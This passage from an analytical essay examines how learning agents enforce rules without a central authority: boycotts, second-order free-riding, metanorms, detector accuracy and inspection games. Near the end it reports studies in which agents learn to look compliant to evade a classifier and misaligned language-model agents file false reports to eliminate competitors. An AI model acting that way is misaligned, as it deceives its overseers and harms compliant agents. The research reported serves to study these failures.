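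More episodes would not remove the error that comes from training. Agents retrained from different random starting points, or seeds, may learn different policies and so have different true returns. Sun and colleagues don't report repeating their training runs. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for learning agents that must respect safety limits, gives an idea of how much results can vary between seeds. It tests eight methods on eight simulated control tasks with up to 20 seeds. With three seeds, the 95% confidence interval reached on average about 40% above and below the mean result. With five, it reached 22%. With ten, it reached about 5% on the easiest tasks but still around 30% on the hardest. Those tasks each involve a single agent, and the percentages combine rewards with safety costs, so they don't transfer directly to an orchard of ten agents. Still, a difference of less than 1% between what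 may be single training runs is very weak evidence.

If the true difference had the opposite sign, mutual compliance would remain an equilibrium, because a lone violator would still lose about 247 apples. But mutual violation would also be an equilibrium. This would make it a coordination game, in which each agent does what it expects the other to do.

The small margin also determines how much misbehaviour the method can tolerate. In the terms of Eliaz's fault-tolerant equilibrium, the large margin supports compliance for *k* = 0, when all the other agents comply. For *k* = 1, when one other agent may already be violating, compliance depends on the small margin of 5.3 apples. Sun and colleagues did not test a third violator.

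### How a second violator weakens the boycott

Under the boycott, a lone violator's return is 481.0. When a second agent also violates, the first violator's return rises 41% to 677.8. Without a boycott, a second violator lowers the first one's return from 935.0 to 844.2, presumably because the two compete for the same apples. Two violators together lose 332.8 apples to the boycott, less than the 454.0 that a lone violator loses.

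These two agents are still worse off violating together than if both complied, in which case each would get 728.1 apples. But each loses only 50.3 apples by violating together, compared with 247.1 for an agent that violates alone.

The formula suggests an explanation, though Sun and colleagues don't discuss it. The boycott term is an average over the labelled agents, so if there are *k* of them, each apple that one collects lowers a boycotter's altered reward by *B*/*k*. At *B* = 2, the reduction is 2 when there is one violator and 1 when there are two, so a boycotter gains half as much by keeping an apple from one of two violators as from a lone violator.

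In the one-step example, suppose a second labelled violator is picking five apples in a distant corner, whatever the compliant agent does. Picking three apples elsewhere is then worth 3 − *B*(5 + 5)/2 = 3 − 5*B*, and picking two at the first violator's tree is worth 2 − *B*(3 + 5)/2 = 2 − 4*B*. The boycott is now worthwhile only above *B* = 1, up from 0.5, because averaging over two violators halves the penalty reduction the compliant agent gets from taking the first violator's apples.

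The claim that averaging contributed to the results is an inference, and there is another possible cause. When a second agent violates, only eight boycotters remain instead of nine, and they have two agents to pursue. The first experiment helps separate the two effects because it had four boycotters for one violator at several values of *B*. The last column below shows the share of a violator's harvest lost to the boycott.

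| Experiment | Boycotters per violator | Weight on each violator's apples, *B*/*k* | Violator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents, one violator, *B* = 1 | 4 | 1 | 16% |
| Five agents, one violator, *B* = 2 | 4 | 2 | 23% |
| Ten agents, one violator, *B* = 2 | 9 | 2 | 49% |
| Ten agents, two violators, *B* = 2 | 4 | 1 | 20% |

Halving the weight while keeping four boycotters per violator reduced the loss from 23% to 16%. Cutting the boycotters per violator from nine to four at the same weight reduced it from 49% to 23%. This suggests that having fewer boycotters per violator matters more than the averaging. The comparison is rough, because ten agents also crowd the orchard more than five and each figure may come from a single training run. Keeping the two violators and raising *B* to 4 would test the effect of averaging directly, because it restores the original weight on each. If the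 averaging were the main cause, each violator's return would fall back towards 481.0.

The averaging could matter much more in large groups. If 80% of agents comply, there are four compliant agents for every violator at any group size, but the weight on each violator falls as the group grows. Among 100 agents with 20 violators, a boycotting ratio *B* of 2 gives each violator's apples a weight of 0.1. By the arithmetic of the one-step example, *B* would have to exceed 10 before a boycotter gave up one apple to make a violator lose two. A ratio that works in a group of five therefore may not work in a group of 100, even if the share of violators is the same.

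One remedy is to add up the violators' rewards instead of averaging them, so that each keeps its full weight *B*. But the boycott term would then grow with the number of violators. With 20 of them, it could be much larger than the boycotter's own harvest and make the effect of any single action hard to detect during learning. Sun and colleagues may have chosen an average to avoid this, although they give no reason.

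Neither version accounts for how serious a violation was. Each apple counts the same whether an agent once took a fourth apple or always takes five, and this includes the apples it was allowed to take. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) propose a decentralised method in which the strength of a punishment depends on how severe the offence was and on a probability of punishing that changes over time. They report that it clearly outperformed existing methods in several sequential social dilemmas. Under this method, punishment of one offender would not have to weaken when another appears, but the punishing agents would still have to divide their time between the two.

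## Who bears the cost of enforcing

A boycott deters violators only if enough compliant agents take part, but taking part reduces their own harvests. At *B* = 1, each compliant agent in the five-agent quota game collected 26.5 fewer apples. An owner that cares only about its own harvest would want its robot to keep to the quota, so that nobody boycotts it, and to leave the boycotting to others. Economists call this second-order free-riding, to distinguish it from first-order free-riding, which is breaking the quota while others keep to it.

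Sun and colleagues rightly call the boycott "a new regulation" in their conclusion. Because agents can break a duty to boycott and may gain by breaking it, the duty also needs enforcement by the paper's own definition.

### The missing third strategy

Suppose each of five harvesters collects 10 apples by complying and 12.5 by violating. A boycotter takes 1 apple from every violator, but loses 0.25 apples of its own harvest each time. For simplicity, violations do no other harm. If every other agent that complies also boycotts, the fifth harvester gets:

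| | Nobody else violates | One other agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply and boycott** | 10 | 9.75 |
| **Comply without boycotting** | 10 | 10 |
| **Violate** | 8.5 | 9.5 |

Violating is the worst choice in both columns, so the boycott seems to deter it. But complying without boycotting is never worse than boycotting, and it is 0.25 apples better when somebody violates. If two harvesters stop boycotting for this reason, a lone violator faces only two boycotters and gains a net 0.5 apples.

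Sun and colleagues compare only the top and bottom rows. Their two-strategy game has a single compliant strategy, which includes the boycott once they introduce it. If $E_i$ stands for complying and boycotting and $C_i$ for complying alone, the comparison they leave out is

$$f_i(E_i, x_{-i}) \ge f_i(C_i, x_{-i}).$$

The experiments also leave it out. In the five-agent game, they changed *B* for all four compliant agents at once, so the 26.5 apples are what each agent loses when all four boycott. They never trained one agent at *B* = 0 while the other three stayed at *B* = 1, so an owner can't tell what its robot would collect in that case.

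Theory predicts the direction of the result but not its size. An agent at *B* = 0 learns to maximise its own harvest, and it could always behave exactly like a boycotter. If the others' behaviour is fixed, boycotting therefore can't beat the best compliant policy that ignores violators. The missing inequality can hold only as an equality, as it does when nobody violates.

This tie makes universal boycotting a weak Nash equilibrium. It isn't subgame-perfect in a single season, because an agent that sees a violation does better by ignoring it. A potential violator who understands this has no reason to fear a boycott by self-interested agents. The threat is credible in Sun and colleagues' simulations because they gave the compliant agents a reward function that makes them carry it out.

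Free-riding might stop before enforcement fails. In the ten-agent game, nine boycotters took 454.0 apples from a lone violator, or about 50 each if they contributed equally. The violator gained only 206.9 apples by breaking the rule, so five boycotters would probably have been enough to deter it. Any one owner could therefore withdraw its robot from the nine without consequences. With only five left, each would be necessary, and an owner might prefer to keep boycotting because each complier lost about 51 apples when a violation went unpunished. This requires potential violators to know how many agents would boycott them, and the owners would still have to agree on which five take part.

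Sun and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They compare the boycotting ratio to a tax rate, since a higher rate brings in more money but may also lead more people to evade the tax. A burdensome boycott could similarly reduce the share of compliant agents, a possibility they leave to future work. But an agent that finds the boycott too burdensome can stop boycotting and still keep to the quota. Their detector would label it compliant because it checks only how agents harvest.

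### Retaliation in repeated play

Agents that meet again have more to lose from a violation. Suppose two harvesters play the quota game every season, and each complies until the other violates, then violates forever. A harvester that always complies gets 3 per season. One that violates gets 5 once and 2 in every later season. With a discount factor of γ per season, compliance is at least as good when

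$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 3γ, so γ must be at least 2/3. This means the gain of 2 from violating must not exceed the total discounted loss from receiving 1 less in each later season.

A harvester loses nothing by retaliating here. Once the other harvester is violating, violating earns 2 and complying earns 1, so each has a reason to carry out the threat. But both would earn more, 3 each, if they forgave each other and went back to complying, and the threat is less of a deterrent to a harvester that expects to be forgiven.

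The threshold applies to a whole season, whereas learning algorithms usually discount each time step. At γ = 0.99 per step, the discount factor is about 0.67 for a season of 40 steps, just above the threshold, and 0.37 for a season of 100 steps, far below it. The harvesters must also notice violations and not know which season is the last. If they knew, both would violate in the last season because no retaliation could follow. They would then have nothing to lose by violating in the season before it, and so on back to the first.

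Permanent retaliation is also indiscriminate. If a hundred harvesters abandon the quota after one violation, they punish the compliant agents along with the violator, and a single malfunction can end compliance for good.

A group can use the same threat more selectively, to make its members boycott. Suppose everyone must boycott any violator, and all return to violating if somebody fails to. An agent that shirks saves the cost *k* of boycotting once, but gets 2 instead of 3 in every later season. It does better to boycott if

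$$k \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

At γ = 2/3, it would sacrifice up to 2 units for a boycott. Repeated play can therefore solve the second-order problem if the agents are patient and can see both who broke the rules and who failed to boycott.

Self-interested players don't have to keep the same partners for this to work. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), Michihiro Kandori studied players who meet a new partner at random in every round. Even if a player knows only what has happened to it, it can respond to a partner's violation by violating against everyone it meets afterward. Its later partners do the same, and the retaliation eventually reaches the original violator. In a group of ten, everyone could be violating by the fifth round.

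This threat sustains compliance if players are patient enough and if a cheated player would rather spread the retaliation than contain it. Kandori also showed that labels recording past conduct let players target violators. Sun and colleagues' detector supplies such labels, but their harvesters share one orchard instead of playing in pairs. An agent that stops restraining itself to punish one neighbour also takes apples that the others might have had.

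### Punishing those who don't punish

Another reply is to punish agents that fail to punish. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called such a rule a metanorm in his 1986 article *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*. In the five-harvester example, taking more than 0.25 apples from anyone who ignores a violator would be enough. But some agent would also have to spend time taking those apples. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) point out in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* that punishing second-order free-riders may create third-order free-riders, and that the regress can continue forever.

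*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the effect of a metanorm in a simple game. Ten agents each choose to contribute to a common pot, defect, or stay out and receive 1. A contributor gives up 1 and adds 3 to the pot, which contributors and defectors share equally. If all ten contribute, each ends up with 2. But each gets back only 0.3 from its own contribution, less than the 1 it gave up, so it would earn more by defecting.

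Dong and colleagues then added punishers, who contribute and also pay 0.35 to take 2 from each agent they punish. They calculated how learning would change the mix of strategies from different starting points:

| What punishers do | Stable cooperation |
|---|---|
| No punishers in the game | None |
| Punish defectors and contributors who don't punish | From some starting points |
| Punish only defectors | None |
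| Punish only defectors, with pressure on contributors and punishers to match the majority | From more starting points |

Without punishers, the agents cycled from contributing to defecting to staying out. Contributing then became attractive again, presumably because a contributor gets back more of what it adds when fewer agents share the common pool.

The third row shows second-order free-riding in its simplest form. Contributors and punishers are identical except that punishers pay 0.35 for each defector. If *k* is this cost and $\theta^{j,D}$ the probability that agent *j* defects, the learning signal for punishing minus the signal for merely contributing is

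$$-k\sum_{j \ne i}\theta^{j,D}.$$

Punishing has a lower expected payoff than contributing whenever another agent might defect. If an agent expects two defectors among the others, the difference is 0.70 units. Agents therefore learn to stop punishing, and defection becomes profitable again.

The metanorm in the second row reverses this pressure, though only one of three simulated groups of learners reached stable cooperation. The result also depends on agents being unable to punish defectors while sparing the contributors who failed to punish, which would have saved an agent 0.35 units for each contributor spared. Dong and colleagues avoid the regress by giving their agents no way to become third-order free-riders.

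A single rule could in principle cover every level: agents must boycott every labelled agent, and any agent that fails to do so is labelled too. The label would apply to an agent that fails to boycott a violator, and to an agent that fails to boycott that agent. With self-interested agents, the rule still depends on repeated play, because they need some future benefit to lose. It also requires a much better detector. Anyone can see whether a robot picked a fourth apple, but a robot that leaves a violator alone may be shirking or may just be on the other side of the orchard. Each added duty to boycott creates more ways to accuse agents falsely.

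### Paying into a fund

Agents can avoid some of this difficulty by paying for enforcement in advance. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe a scheme in which everybody contributes to a central fund before the game, and the fund pays for punishments. A missing payment exposes a second-order free-rider even if nobody has broken the original rule.

The disadvantage of a fund is that agents pay into it even when nobody violates the rule. In the five-harvester example, a boycott costs each participant 0.25 apples per violation and nothing in a season without violations. A fund that charged each harvester 0.1 apples per season would be cheaper only if violations averaged more than 0.4 per season.

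Somebody also has to collect the payments, hold the fund, and carry out the punishments. Dasgupta and Musolesi call the scheme a first step towards a centralised institution. Such an institution resembles the police that Sun and colleagues wanted to avoid, and if it could take payments from unwilling members, it would have the powers of the authorities that impose fines.

These replies further weaken Sun and colleagues' claim to have introduced the problem. Decades earlier, Axelrod and Kandori had studied how people might enforce rules without a central authority, and they addressed the punisher's incentives, which the 2019 paper does not. Earlier learning agents, such as Hughes and colleagues' envious agents, had also punished one another. The claim is reasonable only for the narrower combination of a formal condition on returns in a Markov game, a detector, and a reward function for boycotting.

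### Punishment at a loss and at a profit

The theoretical replies assume that agents can work out the consequences of punishing. Learning agents have to discover them by trial and error, and Dasgupta and Musolesi tested whether they do. Five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in episodes of ten rounds. Depending on the experiment, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), an agent from another pair (third-party punishment), or both after each round. Each agent used separate neural networks to decide whether to cooperate and whether to punish.

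In half of the set-ups, agents also chose their partners by reputation. Cooperating raised an agent's reputation by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1. Punishing a defector raised it by 2, while punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3. An agent played more often when others chose it, so a good reputation could in theory make up for what it lost by punishing.

Punishing cost the punisher 10 units and the target 3. Dasgupta and Musolesi compared two rewards for punishing a defector:

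- With a reward of 7, the punisher lost 3 units overall. No population learned to punish, and all of them ended in defection, even when agents could choose partners by reputation.
- With a reward of 12, the punisher gained 2 units overall. Agents learned to punish, and cooperation became common in every set-up.

Each experiment was repeated 20 times, so such a consistent difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The agents became willing to punish, but only when it was profitable. Choosing partners didn't solve the second-order problem, perhaps because agents could also earn a good reputation just by cooperating.

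The version in which punishing is profitable leaves open who would supply the reward outside the simulation. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare the reward to a legal system that lets punishers take an offender's property. But the offender loses only 3 units and the punisher receives 12, so at least 9 units must come from elsewhere. In the simulation, the environment provides them and determines which punishments are rewarded. In a real orchard, someone would have to supply the extra units and judge which punishments qualify.

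Rewarding punishers had other side effects. With direct punishment, agents at first often punished cooperators, which discouraged cooperation. They then learned that punishing defectors earned a reward, and cooperation rose rapidly after about 350 of the 2,000 episodes. As defectors became rarer, agents had fewer chances to earn the reward, so they punished less, and about a tenth of the population continued to defect.

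Third-party punishment led to more cooperation, but agents kept punishing some cooperators. Populations that used both direct and third-party punishment cooperated most and reached high cooperation fastest, but they had the lowest total reward because each interaction gave agents twice as many chances to make mistakes that reduced it. Direct punishment with partner selection produced the highest total reward. A group that considered only compliance would therefore choose a different system from one that also counted the reward lost to enforcement.

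### Agents built to enforce

Designers can make agents enforce rules without giving them extra reward for it, by changing what they learn from. Dong and colleagues encouraged agents with similar behavior to punish and reward others in similar ways. Sociologists use the term homophily for people's tendency to associate with others who resemble them.

They tested the idea in Cleanup and Harvest with groups of three to ten agents. At each step, an agent could do nothing, or it could reward or penalise any other agent and lose a tenth of that amount from its own reward. A program grouped agents by their effect on the shared resource, such as how much waste they cleaned up. Training then penalised each agent for treating others differently than similar agents did.

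In Cleanup, some agents first learned to reward those who cleaned the river. Others harvested the resulting apples without rewarding the cleaners, and the group's harvest rose and fell. As the pressure to behave alike took effect, all the harvesters began to reward the cleaners, and the group settled into a stable division of labour, with three agents harvesting and two cleaning. Without this pressure, the harvest dropped sharply, especially in the larger groups.

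The agents learned whom to reward, and each had some reason of its own to do so, because clean water produces more apples. But the designers added the extra term that kept them all contributing. An owner who wanted its robot to give up less in rewarding others could remove that term, just as the owner of a strong harvester could refuse the diminishing reward. The robot would then free-ride, which homophily is meant to prevent.

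Vinitsky and colleagues divide the task differently, in a method they call the Classifier Norm Model. Their agents learn which behaviour the group disapproves of, while the designers give them a motive to punish it. It works in three steps:

1. An agent can hit others nearby with a beam. All agents see every such opportunity, what the potential punisher saw beforehand, and whether it fired.
2. Each agent trains its own classifier on this record to predict which behaviour the group would punish.
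3. An agent receives a bonus if it fires when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty if it fires when the classifier does not. It receives neither if it holds its fire.

One hit freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards reduces its reward by 10 and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. Punishing takes up the punisher's turn, but the bonus can make up for this.

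In the test game, sixteen agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries grow faster if most have the same colour, but half of the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. Over 20 training runs, groups with the classifier and bonus were better at settling on a colour than ordinary learners and collected more reward on average, even after subtracting the harm from punishments. They punished at least as much as ordinary learners, but more consistently targeted agents that planted the wrong colour or none.

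Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred to red or green. Early random behaviour had favoured blue, and the agents then learned to enforce it.

The learned norm was fragile too. The researchers normally stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let the classifiers keep learning in a version of Cleanup, the group's return rose early and then fell. They suggest that agents may forget how to treat a violation once it becomes rare. Training each classifier only on punishments its agent had witnessed also worked, but less well than training it on the public record.

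In this method, agents learn what the norm is, but they enforce it because of the bonus. Vinitsky and colleagues compared whole groups with and without the method, so their results don't show whether a single owner would gain by removing the bonus from its own agent. That agent would still benefit from the others' enforcement and could spend its time eating berries.

### Language models and sanctions

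Language models don't need a special bonus to spend resources on sanctions, because their earlier training has given them some inclination to cooperate and to treat others fairly or unfairly. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how models act on this inclination. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a game in which each received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a common project. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members.

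Before each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions received a separate 20 tokens. They could spend one to give another member 1 token, or spend one to take away 3. They kept any tokens they didn't spend, so sanctioning still had a cost, although it didn't reduce what they could contribute to the project. The researchers compared the models with human players from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach:

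| Player | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
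| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3-mini models, which reason at length before they answer, contributed less than the other four. Agents in the groups where cooperation collapsed often justified their choices by citing the Nash equilibrium or the advantages of free-riding. But the results for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning each come from a single run, and all the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

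People mostly punished, while every model gave more rewards than punishments. Llama-3.3-70B contributed about as much as people did while hardly punishing anyone. This may mean that rewards can replace punishment, or that the model would have contributed without either. The agents chose their own groups, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sanctions from the tendency of cooperative models to join the group with sanctions. o3-mini with medium reasoning always joined that group but contributed only about half its tokens.

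The game also doesn't measure self-interest, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues didn't tell the agents what to aim for, and the agents learned from their payoffs only by seeing a record of the last five rounds. An agent whose owner told it to earn as many tokens as possible might be less generous.

The closest tests from 2026 examine punishment itself rather than the choice between groups, and their results are less encouraging. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that the option to punish at a cost lowered contributions in four of the nine models where a comparison was possible, although it raises contributions in human groups. The models that punished most had the steepest declines in contributions, with a correlation of −0.84. The correlation doesn't show which came first, since agents may also punish more when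 others stop contributing. But the two models whose contributions stayed constant never paid to punish anyone.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), groups of four agents played ten rounds, and the option to punish did not increase cooperation for models of any size tested. The agents often punished the wrong targets. Neither retaliation nor the wording of the instructions explained this, and the models most prone to it did it in the first round, before anyone had punished them. The paper presents this as a secondary observation that needs replication. If it holds up, effective enforcement would require such agents to learn whom to punish as well as to pay for punishing.

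## Detecting violations when the detector errs or is misused

Agents willing to give up reward to punish others still need to know whom to punish. In Sun and colleagues' quota experiments, a simple check of each agent's harvest identified violators without error, but many rules are harder to check. An agent may also benefit when the group punishes an innocent rival.

### How accurate a detector must be

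Suppose an agent gains *g* by violating a rule and loses *S* if the others sanction it. The detector labels a violator with probability *d* and a compliant agent with probability *f*, and the others sanction every labelled agent. On average, violating is then worth *g* − *dS* and complying is worth −*fS*. Complying is at least as good when

$$(d - f)\,S \ge g.$$

Wrongly labeling compliant agents as violators weakens deterrence as much as missing violations does. A detector that catches 60% of violators and wrongly labels 10% of compliant agents deters no better than one that catches 50% and never labels a compliant agent. If a detector labels compliant agents and violators at the same rate, no sanction deters violations, because an agent runs the same risk of being sanctioned whatever it does.

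The reasoning about expected sanctions comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968, a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of any alternative. An offender who is indifferent to risk responds only to the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) extends this to mistaken acquittals and convictions. If an authority investigates with probability *p*, acquits a violator with probability ε<sub>A</sub> and convicts a complier with probability ε<sub>C</sub>, then *d* − *f* = *p*(1 − ε<sub>A</sub> − ε<sub>C</sub>), which gives the same condition.

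For the boycott, *g* is the gain from violating when nobody boycotts, and *S* is what the boycott takes from the violator. The last column shows the smallest difference between *d* and *f* that would still deter it:

| Experiment | Gain *g* | Loss *S* | Required *d* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal agents, *B* = 1.0 | 78.6 | 171.6 | 0.46 |
| Five equal agents, *B* = 2.0 | 78.6 | 245.3 | 0.32 |
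| Strong violator, *B* = 1.5 | 222.8 | 240.4 | 0.93 |
| Strong violator, *B* = 2.0 | 222.8 | 250.4 | 0.89 |
| Ten agents, lone violator, *B* = 2.0 | 206.9 | 454.0 | 0.46 |

With five equal agents, a fairly poor detector would be enough. Against the strong violator, even a good one could fail.

The condition behind these figures treats a label as a single draw for the whole episode, although Sun and colleagues' detector can change its labels from step to step. It also assumes that a sanction lowers a wrongly labelled complier's return as much as a violator's, and that agents are indifferent to risk. The last assumption is reasonable for ordinary reinforcement learners because they maximise expected return.

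The assumption that labelling one agent leaves the sanction on the others unchanged is more doubtful. In the ten-agent game, a lone violator lost 454.0 apples to the boycott, but each of two violators lost only 166.4. If a false label diverts the boycott in the same way, one false label could reduce the real violator's loss to less than the 206.9 apples it gains. The effect would probably be smaller, because a wrongly labelled complier can still join the boycott.

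False labels also reduce compliant agents' rewards when nobody violates, because every sanction then falls on an innocent agent. Suppose a detector gives each agent a suspicion score and the group can choose the cutoff for a label. A low cutoff gives *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, and a high one gives *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.05. Both deter a violator in the five-agent game at *B* = 1, since *d* − *f* is 0.60 for the low cutoff and 0.55 for the high one. But each compliant agent loses an average of 51.5 apples per episode under the low cutoff, compared with 8.6 under the high one.

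Compliant agents may respond to detector errors by being too careful. Polinsky and Shavell describe how people take excessive precautions when an authority measures their conduct with some error. Similarly, if the detector sometimes miscounts apples, a robot might take two at a time when the rule allows three.

A harsher boycott can't fully make up for a poor detector, because it can take no more than the violator's whole harvest. This rules out the policy Becker concluded was cheapest if offenders are indifferent to risk, which combines a tiny chance of conviction with an enormous punishment because catching people is expensive. In the five-agent game, the whole harvest would be 1,063.3 apples, so even if a boycott took all of it, *d* − *f* would have to be at least 0.07. The actual boycott was much weaker, and doubling *B* from 1 to 2 increased the loss by less than half.

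Rare punishments are also hard to learn from. A violator that faced a 1% chance of a sanction in each episode would go 50 episodes without one about 60% of the time. Until the first sanction, its experience would suggest that violating increases its reward.

### Sun and colleagues' detector

An exact rule was enough to detect quota violations, but the diminishing reward needed a trained classifier because no single harvest shows which reward function an agent has. Sun and colleagues recorded 10,000 episodes from trained agents, half of which obeyed the regulation, and reduced each episode to its sequence of rewards. They trained a four-layer neural network on 80% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. They describe its accuracy as high and report that it improved with longer sequences.

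On test data with equal numbers of compliers and violators, accuracy is the average of *d* and 1 − *f*, so *d* − *f* equals twice the accuracy minus 1. Deterring the strong violator requires a difference of 0.93 at *B* = 1.5, or an accuracy of about 96%. At *B* = 2, the required accuracy is about 94%. A classifier with 90% accuracy, which would normally count as good, would still leave the strong agent with a reason to violate.

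This calculation assumes that the boycott in the experiment used correct labels. If it used the classifier's labels, the measured loss of 240.4 apples already includes the effect of labeling errors. Sun and colleagues don't make clear which labels it used, and they leave the effect of detection errors to future work.

Longer sequences make the detector more accurate but delay its verdict. If the boycott takes apples at a steady rate, even a perfect detector that needed the first 100 of 1,000 steps to reach a verdict would reduce the sanction by 10%, which is already too much at *B* = 1.5.

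The classifier may also have learned the wrong distinction. In the experiment, the violator was strong and all the compliant agents were weak. Sun and colleagues don't say whether the training data had the same pattern. If it did, the network could have learned to recognise strength, which is visible in how quickly an agent collects apples. It would then keep labelling the strong agent a violator even after that agent started complying, so the boycott would give the agent no reason to comply.

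The paper is inconsistent about what agents know. Its abstract describes agents that decide in isolation and know their own actions but not the states or actions of others. Yet the detector needs the other agents' rewards, and in some cases their actions. Both descriptions can hold only if harvests are public and everything else is private, and only for rules that a detector can check from harvests. For instance, a fishing port's record of each boat's total catch wouldn't show whether any single haul exceeded a limit.

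Who runs the detector also matters. Sun and colleagues trained one for the whole group, for simplicity, and mention that agents could have their own. Whoever maintains a shared detector effectively decides whom the group boycotts, although the problem assumes that no authority exists. If agents have separate detectors, they may disagree about who is a violator, and then only some of them will join each boycott.

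### When violators adapt

A classifier learns whatever separated violators from compliers in its training data. Those violators probably had little reason to look compliant, because being labelled a violator didn't yet carry a penalty. Once it does, an agent that learns by trial and error will favour behaviour that avoids the label, even if it doesn't know how the classifier works or intend to deceive anyone.

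If compliance is the only way to avoid a label, an agent that learns to avoid it does what the group wants. Otherwise, the agent may learn to resemble a complier while keeping most of the gain from violating, and *d* falls without any change to the classifier. The classifier's accuracy on the old test data will still look high, because those data contain only the earlier violators. Retraining on recent behaviour helps, but then the detector and the agents keep changing in response to each other. Sun and colleagues list training detectors while agents are still learning as an open problem.

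An exact rule is safer only if the measurements it uses are reliable. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, point out that someone under inspection can manipulate the data to conceal illegal actions. The inspector therefore faces a strategic opponent, which ordinary statistical tests don't account for.

### When inspection is costly

Sun and colleagues' detector watches everyone all the time at no cost. In an inspection game, checking has a price, so the inspector has to decide when it is worthwhile. Suppose a harvester gains 2 by violating and loses 5 if an inspector catches it. An inspection costs the inspector 1 and always reveals a violation in time to undo the harm. A violation that goes unnoticed costs the inspector 4. The first number in each cell is the harvester's payoff, and the second is the inspector's:

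| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Violate** | −3, −1 | 2, −4 |

If the harvester always complies, the inspector gains nothing from inspecting and stops. The harvester then does better by violating, so inspection becomes worthwhile again, and then so does compliance. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. The inspector checks with probability 2/5, which makes the harvester's expected gain from violating 2 − 5 × 2/5 = 0. The harvester violates with probability 1/4, which makes the inspector's expected loss from not inspecting 4 × 1/4 = 1, the same as its loss from inspecting.

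If a larger fine doubles the harvester's loss to 10, the inspector needs to check only one time in five to keep the harvester indifferent. The harvester still violates one time in four, because that probability depends only on the inspector's payoffs, which haven't changed. Halving the cost of an inspection, by contrast, would cut the violation rate to one in eight.

In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, Tsebelis (1990) analysed crime as a game of this kind between criminals and the police. Spengler (2012) describes an equilibrium in which a higher penalty lowers one side's probability and leaves the other's constant. Spengler explains that Tsebelis disputed Becker's case for maximum penalties and minimum detection because it ignores how the police respond to criminals.

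The result depends on the inspector having no stake in the fine. If the inspector kept it, the harvester would violate one time in nine with a fine of 5 and one time in fourteen with a fine of 10. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) argues more generally that the players' payoffs aren't independent, and that Tsebelis's result is misleading, particularly for tax evasion. In *A Refinement of the Inspection Game*, Pradiptyo (2007) rebuilt the game using findings from empirical studies and found that severity may affect offending, though less certainly than crime prevention programmes do.

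An inspector can do better by committing to an inspection rate in advance. If it announces that it will check 41% of the time, the harvester expects to lose 0.05 by violating, so it complies. The inspector's expected loss is then 0.41, compared with 1 in the random equilibrium. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows that in a game with a limited number of inspections, such a commitment leads to legal behaviour as long as inspections remain. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) reaches a similar conclusion, under reasonable assumptions, for inspections that can raise false alarms.

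The inspector's commitment to carry out checks has to be binding, because the inspector could save money by skipping them once everyone complies. A boycott would have a similar problem if watching others took time away from harvesting, because each agent would prefer to leave the watching to others, just as it would prefer to leave the boycotting to them.

### False reports against competitors

A group can also rely on its members to report violations, which spares the inspector from watching everyone. But a report can remove a competitor, whether or not the competitor did anything wrong. Ye and Steinhardt tested how language model agents use such a system in their three environments:

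- In the social media game, 64 simulated users vote for the marketing posts they prefer. The norms forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
- In the chatbot game, two agents answer the same request and five simulated users choose the better answer. The norms forbid harmful content and violations of privacy.
- In the fishing game, the stock in the shared lake regrows. The norms require sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

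The researchers made half of the agents in each group misaligned, or prone to break the norms. They either trained these agents on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three games, or gave them one of three sets of instructions. The mildest told agents to win at all costs, the next hinted at misusing reports, and the most explicit told them to use reports as a weapon. Testing these four kinds of misaligned agent in three games gave 12 settings. Each game lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers ran each setting with eight random seeds.

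At first, any report immediately removed the accused agent. In the social media and chatbot games, the agents trained on bad data filed many more false reports than well-behaved agents, although nothing in their training concerned reporting. Some of them reasoned explicitly about eliminating competitors. The system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as misaligned ones.

The same kind of agent mostly filed accurate reports in the fishing game. Ye and Steinhardt explain that removing any competitor helps an agent win votes, while a greedy fisher harms everyone who uses the lake, so even a misaligned agent has a reason to report the real culprit. Agents instructed to win at all costs did not make this distinction, and their false reports eliminated most of the fishing group within three rounds.

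Ye and Steinhardt compared this system with four others, for five mechanisms in all:

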